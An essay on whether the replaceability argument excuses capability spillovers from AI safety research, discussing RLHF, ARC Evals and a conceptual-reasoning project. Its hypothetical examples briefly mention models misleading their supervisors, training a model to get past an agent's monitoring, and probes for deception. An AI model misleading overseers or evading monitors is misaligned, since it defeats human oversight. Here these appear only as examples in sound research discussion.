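# Does the replaceability argument prove too much when applied to AI safety research?

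## Counterfactual impact, replaceability and capability spillovers

According to the replaceability argument, an act has little impact if someone else would otherwise have done the same thing. The argument is familiar from career advice, and people also use it in AI safety to answer worries about the side effects of research, such as capability spillovers.

Suppose a researcher finds a training method that makes AI models less likely to mislead their users. The method also makes the models more useful in general, so companies adopt it, sell more, and spend the money on stronger models. A colleague complains that the researcher has sped up the technology whose dangers the work should reduce. The researcher replies that this hardly counts, because some company would have found the method within months anyway. The colleague then asks whether that company's models would also have become less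 misleading a few months later. If so, replaceability reduces the good the researcher did as well as the harm.

Safety research aims to reduce the chance that AI systems cause serious harm. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It restricts its agenda to work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", which includes tests for dangerous abilities, safer training methods, monitoring of systems in use and preparation for failures. These definitions classify research by its purpose, so safety research can also make a model more powerful, as the word "merely" allows.

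A capability spillover is the contribution that a piece of safety research makes to AI capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls these spillovers "capabilities externalities" and compares two ways of raising a model's score on a safety measure. A researcher can raise that score alone, or raise it together with general capabilities such as accuracy and reasoning on ordinary tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika think the joint improvement has an unclear effect on overall safety, since a more intelligent model avoids more mistakes but can also do more damage. In one of their examples, a model can become more truthful by becoming more honest, by getting better at judging how sure it should be, or by knowing more, which is a capability.

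Hendrycks and Mazeika also hold safety research to a counterfactual standard: it should improve safety more than would have happened by default. They apply this to anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs unlike those a model was trained on. Among the image-recognition models they compared, the more accurate ones also tended to detect anomalies better. So a method that only raises accuracy adds no safety beyond what the rest of the field would have produced anyway.

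### A method with two effects

People in AI safety have argued most about the spillover from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates early experiments, on Atari games and simulated robots, to 2017. Training a language model this way usually takes three steps. First, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Next, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any answer. Finally, the language model trains to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started, because otherwise it may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that the method relies heavily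 on comparisons because qualities such as politeness or harmlessness rarely come down to one correct answer, and people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

People who compare answers reward helpful ones as well as harmless ones, though. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team applied RLHF to the company's GPT-3 model to produce InstructGPT. On a test of truthfulness, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs when prompted to be respectful, but did no better on two tests of bias. The team's raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the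 original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

RLHF lowered scores on some public language tests, a drop the team called an "alignment tax" and could greatly reduce by changing the training. But producing a model less than a hundredth the size that does customers' tasks more to their liking is a capability gain on any reasonable reading of "better or more cheaply".

Researchers who work on RLHF for the sake of safety sometimes acknowledge in print that their work may also advance capabilities. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialists' feedback, answers a self-assessment question about how the work might hasten danger by saying that better reward models may bring further capability gains in leading systems. Acknowledging a spillover doesn't settle how much weight it should get. In the 2023 discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, critics put a large figure on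 the harm RLHF had done, and Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers, responded that replaceability was "a huge correction term".

### Replaceability in career advice

Christiano wanted to correct for the gap between the apparent effect of a piece of work and its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened if they had not. The standard illustration is a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations and so seems to have saved a hundred lives. But if the surgeon had chosen another career, somebody else would probably have held the post and performed most of those operations. The example appears in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, which Benjamin Todd wrote in 2015 for 80,000 Hours, an organisation he co-founded. It advises people on careers that do good, and the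 replaceability argument was one of the key ideas it started out with.

The philosopher William MacAskill, another of its founders, put numbers on the idea in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity in the developing world. Charity jobs attract many applicants, so if Sophie turned the job down, a slightly less efficient worker might take it and save nine. Her counterfactual impact would then be one life a week. The replacement share is the fraction of an effect that would have come about without the work, here nine tenths. Counterfactual impact is the direct effect multiplied by one minus that share: 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1.

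MacAskill used the example to argue that Sophie would do more good by taking a highly paid job and giving most of her salary away. He then extended the argument to lucrative jobs that do harm. Suppose Sophie's best-paid option is to work as an engineer for a petrochemical company, whose emissions contribute to climate change. If she refuses, another engineer will accept, and the company will emit about as much either way. Her taking the job therefore makes nobody worse off, and the people who receive her donations are better off. MacAskill made a similar argument about a trader whose speculation on wheat hurts the global poor. He argued that the trade is so competitive that the harm "would have happened anyway", although he granted that a different trader would have hurt different people.

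MacAskill applied the replaceability discount to good and harm alike. The lives Sophie saves at the charity are discounted for the same reason as the engineer's emissions. The harmful job comes out ahead only because of the donations, which he had a separate reason for leaving at nearly full value. Most people in lucrative careers give away very little, so whoever took the job in Sophie's place would probably not have made the gifts. A safety researcher who wants to discount a spillover but not the benefit needs a similar reason for treating them differently. It isn't enough, at least on its face, that other people would have made the discovery, because that applies to the benefit as much as to the spillover.

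Todd's 2015 post largely corrects how people had come to use the argument. Someone considering a harmful job might reason that another person would do it anyway, and so ignore the direct harm. Someone considering a job at an excellent charity might ignore the direct good for the same reason. Todd rejected both conclusions in most circumstances, because replaceability shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. If the true impact is half the apparent one, a large good or harm is still large.

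The size of the discount matters a great deal, even in MacAskill's own example. In his overall comparison of careers, he guessed that half the benefit of a charity job would happen anyway, which he considered conservative. With a discount of one half instead of nine tenths, Sophie saves five lives a week instead of one. The replaceability argument does not determine which figure is right, so somebody has to find out what the charity would have done otherwise.

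Todd gave three reasons to doubt that the discount is usually close to total. First, an employer may fail to find anyone else at the same salary, so the post stays empty and the person who turned it down was not replaceable. Second, the person who gets an offer is normally the employer's first choice, and the next candidate may be much worse; organisations often told him that they found hiring hard. Third, the candidate who loses out goes to work somewhere else, perhaps on something just as valuable, and that work belongs in the comparison too. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, had already extended this third point. The displaced candidate takes a job that a third person would have had, and that person then displaces a fourth, so comparing oneself with one's immediate replacement captures only the first of these displacements.

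The post ended with an apology for how 80,000 Hours had presented replaceability. It had at times oversimplified the argument, had suggested that direct impact was typically near zero, and had used the argument as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. Todd also worried that it had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including his own. This is good evidence that people who accept the discount for harms also apply it to benefits, and that doing so can do harm. It doesn't show that they are wrong to apply it to both. Todd objected to the size of the discount for both harms and benefits, and he proposed no rule for making it large for one and small for the other.

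The same reasoning applies beyond jobs. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, applies it to donations (would someone else have filled the charity's funding gap?) and to fundraising. It applies at least as well to scientific findings. Although a vacant post can stay vacant, a finding that nobody makes this year can still be made next year, so the question is often how much later someone else would have made it. Todd's point about the displaced candidate also applies to findings, and it counts against the researcher in the opening case. A company team that no longer has to discover the training method can work on its next improvement, which may then come sooner.

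### Proving too much

MacAskill saw that his argument might lead to conclusions he would reject. He set aside what he called reprehensible careers, and admitted that if an argument ended by recommending work as a hit man, one might fairly take that to refute its premises. The worry is that the argument proves too much, meaning that, if sound, it would also establish something its user rejects. *Proving Too Much* (Alexander, 2013) gives the example of someone who says that nobody can be an atheist because it is impossible to disprove the existence of God. It is equally impossible to disprove the existence of Bigfoot, so the same argument would forbid disbelief in Bigfoot, yet the speaker presumably doesn't believe in Bigfoot.

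The charge that an argument proves too much has a long history. In the eleventh century, Anselm argued that God must exist, since God is by definition the greatest conceivable being and a being that exists is greater than one that does not. The monk Gaunilo answered that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. Mizrahi's *On Proving Too Much* uses this exchange to show that the charge can mean different things. The critic may think that a premise is false, that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, or, more modestly, that the premises support the conclusion but not enough to establish it. Gaunilo's island is compatible with any of these, so it indicates that Anselm's argument has a fault without identifying which one.

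The argument in the opening case is that the spillover hardly counts because a company would have found the method within months. By the same reasoning, the safety benefit hardly counts either. The researcher can't comfortably accept that conclusion, having done the work for the sake of the benefit, but a critic who thinks most safety research is a waste of effort can. The charge that the argument proves too much therefore has force only against someone who both uses the discount and believes in the work.

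According to the consistency objection, anyone who discounts the spillovers of safety research as replaceable must discount its benefits on the same ground. A researcher might respond in several ways. Perhaps no company would have found the method so soon, in which case the spillover was less replaceable than the researcher claimed. Producing an effect a few months early may also matter a good deal, even if it would have happened anyway. Or the benefit and the spillover may differ in some respect that is hidden when one is substituted for the other in the argument, as God and a perfect island arguably do in Gaunilo's parody of the ontological argument.

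When a safety researcher uses the replaceability argument to excuse a capability spillover, does the argument also reduce the safety benefit to the same degree? If so, is there still enough reason to do the research?

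## The consistency objection, premise by premise

Paul Christiano faced the consistency objection in early 2023, in an online argument about whether RLHF had done more harm than good. He had worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which attracted an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* explains why Christiano still endorsed that work.

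### The exchange over RLHF

Christiano saw RLHF as a first step. He argued that researchers can hardly make progress on the harder problems of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) until they have built the basic solutions and seen where they fail. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same technical parts as RLHF. And people who build working systems from these ideas gain experience that will help with later methods, even quite different ones.

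Christiano's critics charged that RLHF also made AI systems more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous capabilities closer. He thought RLHF mattered little to companies' income at the time, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He also argued that safety researchers' accidental contribution to AI progress is probably small, since they are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. Slower progress now, he added, might mean more abrupt progress later, once people noticed how capable the models already were. Finally, he argued that as RLHF became more important commercially, it became "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it", meaning that there were more than enough reasons for others to develop it without him.

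Only Christiano's point about overdetermination is a replaceability argument. His other answers imply that the spillover was small, or not very harmful, whoever caused it. He could keep them all even if the consistency objection succeeded.

One commenter replied that Christiano's work on RLHF was net neutral if people with no interest in alignment would have developed it anyway, and net negative if they would not have, because it advanced capabilities.

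Christiano rejected both halves of the commenter's argument. Even if others would have done the work, he wrote, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and this is the main kind of effect that anything has in most of science and engineering. By the commenter's reasoning, scaling up language models would also make no difference to the arrival of human-level AI, since people would have scaled them up for other purposes. If nobody else would have done the work, the spillover is a harm, but most things do some harm, and this one has to be weighed against the benefits.

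He was plainly right that someone has to do the weighing. He was also right about timing, but if doing something sooner matters a lot, it matters for the spillover as well as for the benefit. In his own comparison, scaling up language models sooner also advances capabilities sooner. A researcher can't dismiss the harm by saying that others would have caused it, and then count the benefit because it came early, unless an early start matters more for the benefit than for the harm.

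Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong, complained that people defending work on RLHF had been inconsistent over time. He thought ChatGPT owed a great deal of its success to RLHF, and he had been arguing with people about the method for two years. He recalled that nobody in those conversations had based their case on the claim that others would do the same work anyway. Instead, people had told him that their work on RLHF was counterfactually relevant, and that it plausibly or even probably wouldn't happen without them. He remembered Christiano thinking that RLHF was unlikely to have a large commercial effect, because otherwise more capabilities researchers would have been working on it. Habryka admitted that he might be misremembering the details.

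If his memory was accurate, defenders of RLHF had discounted the spillover in two ways at different times. When few other people worked on the method, they took this as a sign that it had little commercial value. Once its commercial value was obvious, they said other people would surely have done the work anyway. Either inference can be reasonable, but a researcher who can use both will rarely count a spillover in full. Arguing from the absence of competitors also means conceding that nobody else is about to do the work, which makes it harder to claim later that the work was replaceable.

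Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF eventually. He thought doing it earlier was valuable because researchers could then start on the next problem. Early work could also steer people towards a cleaner and more flexible method. His team worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, and otherwise "it would have got done later when it mattered".

This removes most of the apparent contradiction. A researcher can truthfully say in 2019 that nobody else will do the work for years, and in 2023 that somebody would have done it by now. Christiano also sketches, in a few lines, a reason for treating the two effects differently. If safety researchers could learn from RLHF during years when companies had little use for it, the early start helped the researchers more than the companies. But this depends on RLHF having had little effect on commercial progress in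 those years, which was much of what Habryka disputed.

Elsewhere in the discussion, Christiano did apply the discount to the benefits of his own work. He had expected techniques that build on RLHF, such as debate, to become interesting on fairly small language models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about a hundred. Most of this follow-up work didn't go well even on GPT-3 and seems to have started working only later. The early start on RLHF was therefore worth less than he had hoped, since safety researchers could have waited for someone else to do it and meanwhile worked on approaches better suited to small models. Christiano called this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work.

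### AutoGPT and the evaluators

A shorter example, from a discussion of whether people should stop advancing AI capabilities, concerns ARC Evals, a group that tested whether AI models were becoming capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. The group paid particular attention to agents, programs in which a language model takes many steps towards a goal. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, written at the group's request, defends publishing information about such capabilities, arguing that it significantly improves society's ability to handle the risks.

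The information may also have given people ideas. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which described the model's risks, included an account of ARC Evals' tests. One commenter suggested that this account had inspired AutoGPT, a 2023 program that let GPT-4 pursue a goal by repeatedly prompting itself. But the commenter understood that lots of people were doing similar things anyway, such as the developers of LangChain, a toolkit for building software around language models. The commenter therefore thought the evaluators had probably made no more than a few weeks' difference, while the benefits of their work seemed "quite strong".

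The commenter discounted the harm by asking who else would have caused it, but didn't ask who else would have produced the benefit. Perhaps OpenAI would have run similar tests itself, or another group would have run them a few weeks later. If so, the evaluators deserve credit for only a few weeks of benefit too, and "quite strong" describes the tests better than it describes the difference ARC Evals made.

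Still, the evaluators are easier to defend than Christiano. The people who would have built something like AutoGPT were developers making tools for language models, and there is no obvious reason to think they would have tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities and reported the results. If nobody else was ready to do that testing, then only the harm was replaceable. The commenter may well have had this in mind but doesn't say so.

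### The argument in steps

It's easier to see what the objection depends on when its steps are numbered. The person who excuses the spillover accepts the first three:

1. People should get credit or blame only for the part of an effect that would not have come about without them.
2. Most of the spillover from this piece of safety research would have come about anyway, because others would soon have made the same discovery.
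3. So the researcher deserves little blame for the spillover.

The critic adds the rest:

4. If others would soon have made the discovery, the safety benefit would have come about anyway to the same extent as the spillover.
5. So the researcher deserves equally little credit for the benefit.
6. A benefit reduced this far does not give enough reason to do the research.
7. So anyone who excuses the spillover in this way should accept that there is not enough reason to do the research.

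Steps 3, 5 and 7 follow from the others, which leaves four premises to test.

**Premise 1 is that only counterfactual impact counts.** The replaceability argument depends on this standard, so a defender can't easily give it up. But it can mislead when several people reason the same way. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply to Christiano from the AI safety company Conjecture, warns that if every alignment researcher took his stance, their small accelerations would quickly add up. Suppose two safety teams are working on the same method. If either stopped, the other would finish a month later, but if both stopped, nobody would find the method for five years. Each team hastens the method by only a month, although together they hasten it by about five years.

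The opposite error, counting the same impact twice, is also possible. Another commenter in the RLHF discussion gave the example of two co-founders, neither of whom would have started their company without the other. The whole company is each founder's counterfactual impact, so their impacts add up to twice what they achieved. A team choosing its own next project should therefore ask what happens if that team drops out, and people deciding on a policy for all safety researchers should ask what happens if all of them drop out. But both ways of counting apply equally to the benefit and the harm. If the two teams together brought the method forward by five years, they also brought its spillover forward by five years.

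**Premise 2 is that others would soon have produced the spillover.** Habryka doubted this for RLHF. He said Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have set up its own RLHF system by the time ChatGPT appeared, and much of its staff had come from the same group of people. Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would pretty obviously have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced. He thought Schulman was himself motivated by safety and might have stayed away from the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI.

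Conjecture argued more generally that a market uses good ideas quickly only when many informed people compete to find them, and that before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the front of the field, under little commercial pressure. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. People around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and laboratories then began to train models to use it. Companies can evidently fail for years to use an available idea that would be profitable for them.

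These are good reasons for caution about high replacement shares, but they don't help the consistency objection, which depends on premise 2 as much as the defender does. If others would not soon have produced the spillover, the researcher can't appeal to replaceability, so the harm counts nearly in full. The objection then gives no reason to discount the benefit.

**Premise 4** is that the benefit is as replaceable as the spillover. The argument for it is that both come from one discovery, so whoever makes the discovery later will bring about both. Christiano's own remarks support this for part of what RLHF achieved. Some critics worried that RLHF would hide a model's faults and so discourage people from fixing them properly. He answered that people who run into a problem that RLHF can fix "will just do RLHF later", and that cruder methods can fix most of the same problems. If so, the everyday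 improvements, such as fewer toxic answers, were probably about as replaceable as the commercial ones.

But Christiano valued RLHF mainly as a base for debate and similar methods, and as a source of realistic examples of models misleading the people who supervise them. A company that only needed a better chatbot might have got most of what it wanted by training on good sample conversations, which Christiano thought would have worked about as well for ChatGPT. That would have replaced much of the spillover but not the research he cared about. So premise 4 is fairly convincing for the everyday benefits of RLHF and much less so for the research benefits.

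**Premise 6 is that the reduced benefit is not enough reason to do the research.** Whether this is true depends on how large the reduction is and on what the researcher could do instead.

### What equal discounts do to the balance

The consistency objection has a strong version and a moderate one. According to the strong version, others would have produced everything, so both effects vanish and the research was pointless. This was the commenter's first possibility, that RLHF work was net neutral. According to the moderate version, both effects shrink by the same fraction but neither vanishes.

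Call the gross benefit of a piece of research B and its gross harm H, measured in the same units, and suppose for now that the only harm is the spillover. "Gross" means before any allowance for what others would have done. With r_B and r_H as the replacement shares of the benefit and the harm, the researcher's counterfactual impact is

Net value = (1 − r_B)B − (1 − r_H)H.

The strong version sets both shares to 1, which makes the net value zero. Hardly anyone who uses the replaceability argument believes this. Christiano thought RLHF would have come "sooner or later", and the AutoGPT commenter allowed for a few weeks' difference. If the timing of either effect matters at all, a share of 1 is too high.

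In the moderate version the shares are equal but less than 1. If both are r, the formula becomes

Net value = (1 − r)(B − H).

Since 1 − r is positive, discounting B and H equally doesn't change the sign of the net value, which is still positive when B is greater than H and negative when H is greater than B.

This lets us repair the commenter's dilemma, which left out cases in which others would have done part of the work, or done it later. The dilemma also assumed without argument that RLHF's harms were greater than its benefits. If that assumption is true and the shares are equal, the net value rises from B − H, which is negative, to zero as r rises from 0 to 1. The commenter's verdict of neutral or negative therefore holds for the intermediate cases too. But if the benefits were greater than the harms, the same formula makes the work positive or at worst neutral.

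If replaceability discounts benefits and harms by the same share, it can't justify research that does more harm than good, and researchers whose work does more good than harm don't need it. Christiano thought that RLHF's benefits outweighed its harms. If he was right, he could have defended RLHF without arguing that it was overdetermined. If he was wrong, equal discounts would only have made his mistake less harmful, since a mistake about the balance does less damage when most of that damage would have happened anyway.

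The table shows the net value of a hypothetical piece of research, with a gross benefit of 10 and a gross harm of 12, under several assumptions about who else would have done the work.

| Share of benefit replaced (r_B) | Share of harm replaced (r_H) | Remaining benefit | Remaining harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.2 | +8.8 |
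| 0.5 | 0.9 | 5 | 1.2 | +3.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | −5 |

Without any discount for replaceability, the research does slightly more harm than good. If others would have produced nine tenths of both the benefit and the harm, the net effect is a tenth as large but still harmful. Someone who discounts only the harm by nine tenths mistakenly gets +8.8, the error that the consistency objection is meant to catch. If others would have produced half the benefit and nine tenths of the harm, the research does much more good than harm, at +3.8. If the benefit is easier to replace than the harm, research that looked only slightly harmful turns out to be much worse.

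### The next best project

Discounting benefit and harm equally can still change what a researcher ought to do. Suppose that another piece of research has a benefit of 12 and a harm of 10, and that others would have produced nine tenths of each. Its net value is 2 before the discount and 0.2 after it. The researcher could instead take up a neglected problem that nobody else would work on, with a benefit of 1 and no spillover. The first project is worth twice as much as the neglected one before the discount, but only a fifth as much after it.

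The researcher has to discount the alternative too. If others would also have done nine tenths of the work on the neglected problem, the researcher's work on it is worth 0.1, and the popular project is better. A discount that applied equally to every safety project would not change their ranking. It would matter only when comparing those projects with something else, such as the cost of the research or a quite different career. It mattered in the case of MacAskill's Sophie because her donations would have been much harder to replace than her charity work.

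Premise 6 is therefore sometimes true, but for a more ordinary reason than the strong version of the objection suggests. High replaceability can be a good reason to leave a method like RLHF to the companies and work on something they would neglect. Christiano conceded something close to this when he said that safety researchers could have waited. But the high replaceability of some safety research doesn't make the whole field pointless, because other safety research is much less replaceable.

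### How unequal the shares have to be

Research with more gross harm than gross benefit can come out ahead only if others would have replaced more of the harm than of the benefit. The formula also gives the size of the difference. The net value is positive when

(1 − r_B) / (1 − r_H) > H / B.

For the research in the table, H / B is 1.2. If others would have produced nine tenths of the harm, r_B has to be below 0.88. A gap of just over two percentage points between the shares is enough because, when both shares are high, a small gap makes a large relative difference to what remains. With a harm of 30 instead of 12, r_B would have to be below 0.7. With a harm of 100, no value of r_B would be low enough, since the tenth of the harm that others would not have caused equals the whole benefit.

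Although such a small gap can be enough for a defender, nobody can estimate replacement shares to within two percentage points. Christiano and Habryka had both thought about RLHF for years, and they disagreed about whether anyone outside a small circle of safety-minded people would have developed it in time for ChatGPT. When gross benefit and gross harm are close, a researcher can get either verdict by changing one share slightly, and most researchers would like to conclude that their own work is worth doing.

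A comment on *a note about differential technological development*, a post about advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, gives a further reason to worry about this. Most of the ways such research might help with alignment lie in the future, so one can argue for any conclusion about its net effect. Conjecture added that money, publications and prestige all reward work on capabilities, so people will find arguments for it more easily than arguments against. It wanted the case for any such work to be "overwhelming". That seems too strict for a spillover that may be minor, but the concern is reasonable, and Christiano partly shared it. In the same discussion, he said that researchers doing riskier experiments probably underestimate the dangers of their own work, both because they are attached to it and because the least worried people are the ones who do it. He therefore thought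 outside oversight was reasonable.

So replaceability can justify net-harmful work only if a larger share of the harm than of the benefit would have happened anyway. To show this, a defender has to either identify people who would have supplied the spillover without as much of the benefit, or explain why an early start was worth more to safety than to capabilities. The developers around LangChain are a plausible example of such people, provided that nobody else was about to test GPT-4 the way ARC Evals did.

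## When the benefit and the spillover come from the same finding

For some findings, the two replacement shares must be equal. Suppose a safety team discovers that changing one setting during training makes a model invent fewer facts and also makes it cheaper to run. Anyone who rediscovers the setting gets both effects. If others would have supplied nine tenths of the savings, they would have supplied nine tenths of the accuracy gain too, so r_B and r_H are both 0.9. The team could still argue that finding the setting early helps safety more than it helps capabilities, but it couldn't argue that only the savings are replaceable.

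Most projects are less tidy. A team that develops a method usually also studies where it fails, collects data and writes warnings for other users, and some of this work serves safety alone. Call the gross benefit of the method B₁ and the gross benefit of the safety-only work B₂, and suppose that all the spillover comes from the method. If others would have replaced a fraction q of the method and a fraction s of the safety-only work, then

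r_B = (qB₁ + sB₂) / (B₁ + B₂) and r_H = q.

The share for the benefit is an average of q and s, weighted by how much benefit each part brings. If there is no safety-only work, B₂ is zero and the shares are equal. Otherwise, they differ whenever q and s differ. The formula assumes that whoever rediscovers the method builds the same thing, which often isn't true either.

### Copying the method without the study

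A company that wants a better product has a reason to rediscover a useful method, but much less reason to spend a year finding out when it fails. Suppose the method has a benefit of 6 and a spillover harm of 12, and the study of its failures has a benefit of 4. Without the research, the company would still have produced nine tenths of the method's benefit and harm, but none of the study's benefit. Then r_B is 0.54 and r_H is 0.9, so the research adds 4.6 of benefit and 1.2 of harm. Its net value is 3.4, even though its gross harm of 12 is greater than its gross benefit of 10.

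This defence covers the project only as a package. Taken separately, the method has a net value of 0.1 × (6 − 12) = −0.6, and the study has a net value of 4. If the team had waited for the company to find the method and then studied the method's failures, it would have kept nearly all of the 4 and caused none of the harm. The study can justify developing the method only if the team couldn't have done the study otherwise, perhaps because the company would have kept its version secret. Christiano's hope of learning from RLHF's failures raises the same difficulty, since safety researchers could have waited for someone else's version.

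### A different version of the same idea

A company may also rediscover the general idea but build something different with it. For example, a safety team might train a model on the judgements of raters who check each answer against sources. Without the team's work, a company would have used its customers' ratings instead and ended up with a product that sells just as well but tells people what they want to hear. The company would have produced almost all of the spillover but much less of the benefit.

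This is probably the best case for a defender, because waiting for the company would not have produced the safer version. But it depends on companies adopting that version and keeping it. If they switch to customers' ratings after a year, the team has gained little more than a year of better answers. Sometimes the company's version would have been worse for safety than no method at all. A replacement share can't go below zero, so the damage the team prevented has to count as a separate benefit.

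The replacement may also be less capable, which weakens the defender's case. Suppose a team invents a fast way to read a model's internal calculations for signs of deception, while another safety group is about to finish a slow one. The slow version is fast enough for inspecting a model before its release, but only the team's version is fast enough for companies to use throughout training, where it also makes their models stronger. Without the team, the other group would still have produced most of the benefit but hardly any of the spillover.

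In other cases, nobody else would have caused the harm. A team might test the monitoring around an AI agent by training a model to get past it, when another group would have found most of the same gaps by hiring human experts. Suppose the project has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 12. If the other group would have produced four fifths of the benefit, and nobody else would have caused any of the harm, the project's net value is 2 − 12 = −10. Without any discount for replaceability, it would have been 10 − 12 = −2. So accounting for the different shares of the benefit and harm that others would have produced may make a project look worse. The result depends heavily on who the likely replacement is, because a company will usually reproduce what makes a model useful, while another safety group will usually reproduce what makes it safe.

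### The dispute over conceptual reasoning

In 2026 people argued over a project that doesn't fit neatly into any of these cases. A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants to make AI models better at conceptual reasoning. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) uses the term for reasoning about questions where evidence is limited and nobody can practically verify the answer, so people have to rely on argument. Such questions are common in philosophy and in AI safety, for instance when researchers plan for systems more capable than any human. Models learn best where training gives them plenty of reliable feedback, so they tend to be worse at these questions than at mathematics or coding. The team hopes to improve this skill selectively, so that AI can help reduce the risks earlier relative to when it gains more dangerous abilities.

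A critic on LessWrong thought this kind of work was a bad bet. The critic argued that AI models are poor at alignment research for many of the same reasons they are poor at AI research in general: they handle messy concepts badly and are unreliable at tasks without a known right answer. Fixing these faults would probably accelerate AI progress as a whole, leaving less time for efforts that better AI can't speed up much, such as campaigning for a pause in AI development. The critic also doubted that weak reasoning was the main obstacle to handing safety research over to AI, since people would first have to trust the AI to do it honestly.

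Supporters of such work sometimes answer that they are unlikely to help companies make real progress, because companies have already spent billions looking for it. The critic replied that it is hard to hold three claims together:

- It is very tractable to make models better at the reasoning that safety research needs.
- This reasoning overlaps with the capabilities that companies want.
- Companies have already made the easy gains in capabilities.

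If the overlap is complete, the critic is right. Any easy gain in the reasoning that safety needs would also be an easy gain in capabilities, and companies would have made it already. This closely resembles the consistency objection, because the defender estimates the harm by assuming that others have left little to find, and the benefit by assuming that they have left a lot. The critic accepted that the work might fail, but then it would do no good either.

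If the overlap is only partial, though, all three claims can be true. One of the team's researchers made this point in a reply, using the example of one of the few living speakers of Ainu, a language of northern Japan, who wants AI models to be able to debate ethics in it. Debating ethics in Ainu has a great deal in common with debating ethics in English. The speaker has little hope of making models better at doing it in English, but could certainly make them much better at doing it in Ainu.

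The researcher thought that philosophy might be similar, because a model can have a skill and fail to use it on an unfamiliar subject. While building a set of questions about decision theory, the team sometimes saw Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 or 3.7 conclude that an action was better "because 0>1". The researcher didn't remember these models making such bad mathematical mistakes elsewhere. A few examples might teach such a model to apply its existing arithmetic skills to decision theory, which would make it better at decision theory without improving its arithmetic.

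### General techniques and narrow datasets

The team found it harder to say whether a technique could improve models' philosophy and nothing else. The critic pointed to the discovery that models do better when asked to think step by step. This seemed fairly harmless, but it helped lead to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies might likewise take a technique that safety researchers developed for philosophy and apply it to AI research.

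The researcher granted that techniques generalise by default, and concluded that the team should mostly work on something else. If a new training technique is broadly useful, other researchers or a future AI model will find it, so there is little point in the team finding it first. The researcher considered this redundancy a stronger reason to avoid such projects than the spillover. Someone who used replaceability only as an excuse would have argued that the team may as well develop the technique, since companies will find it anyway. The researcher also discounted the benefit for replaceability, as the consistency objection requires, and decided that too little benefit remained to justify the work.

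The reply recommends narrower work, such as building datasets and writing the prompts and grading instructions that existing techniques need in order to work for philosophy. One suggestion was to record philosophers' discussions. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, which Oesterheld posted in November 2025, describes a dataset of this kind. It contains positions, critiques of them, and experts' ratings of the critiques on seven criteria, including strength, correctness and clarity. By August 2026, Cooper and colleagues had collected 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. To validate the ratings, four to six people independently rated each of about fifty arguments, then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. A company seems unlikely to do this in the course of building a better coding model.

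The researcher defends these datasets mainly on the grounds that the overlap is small, so H in the net-value formula is small to begin with. Suppose a philosophy dataset has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 1, and others would have produced half the benefit and none of the harm anyway. Its net value is 5 − 1 = 4. A general technique with a benefit of 10 and a harm of 12, both nine tenths replaceable, has a net value of −0.2. The dataset's net value is much higher, even with no discount on its harm. The researcher also cited a separate post, *A simple argument about capabilities externalities versus opportunity costs*, for the same conclusion.

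The reply contains one replaceability argument. The researcher wasn't very worried about spillovers into general abilities, such as AI research, because companies already work so hard on those directly. It is legitimate here to discount the harm more than the benefit, because a company that trains its models on programming would produce most of the dataset's general improvement anyway, but not expert ratings of philosophical arguments. This works only because the harm and the benefit have little in common. If they overlapped a lot, the harm would be larger, and this reason for discounting it separately would no longer hold.

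### How small is the overlap?

The critic's evidence for a large overlap included cases where training on logic problems improved models' results on unrelated mathematics tests. The researcher answered that capabilities researchers usually describe such transfer as limited at smaller scales. When the researcher proposed philosophy datasets, capabilities researchers often said the material wouldn't help much because it was too far from the tasks people use models for. The researcher admitted exceptions, such as training models to follow instructions, and didn't claim to be an expert.

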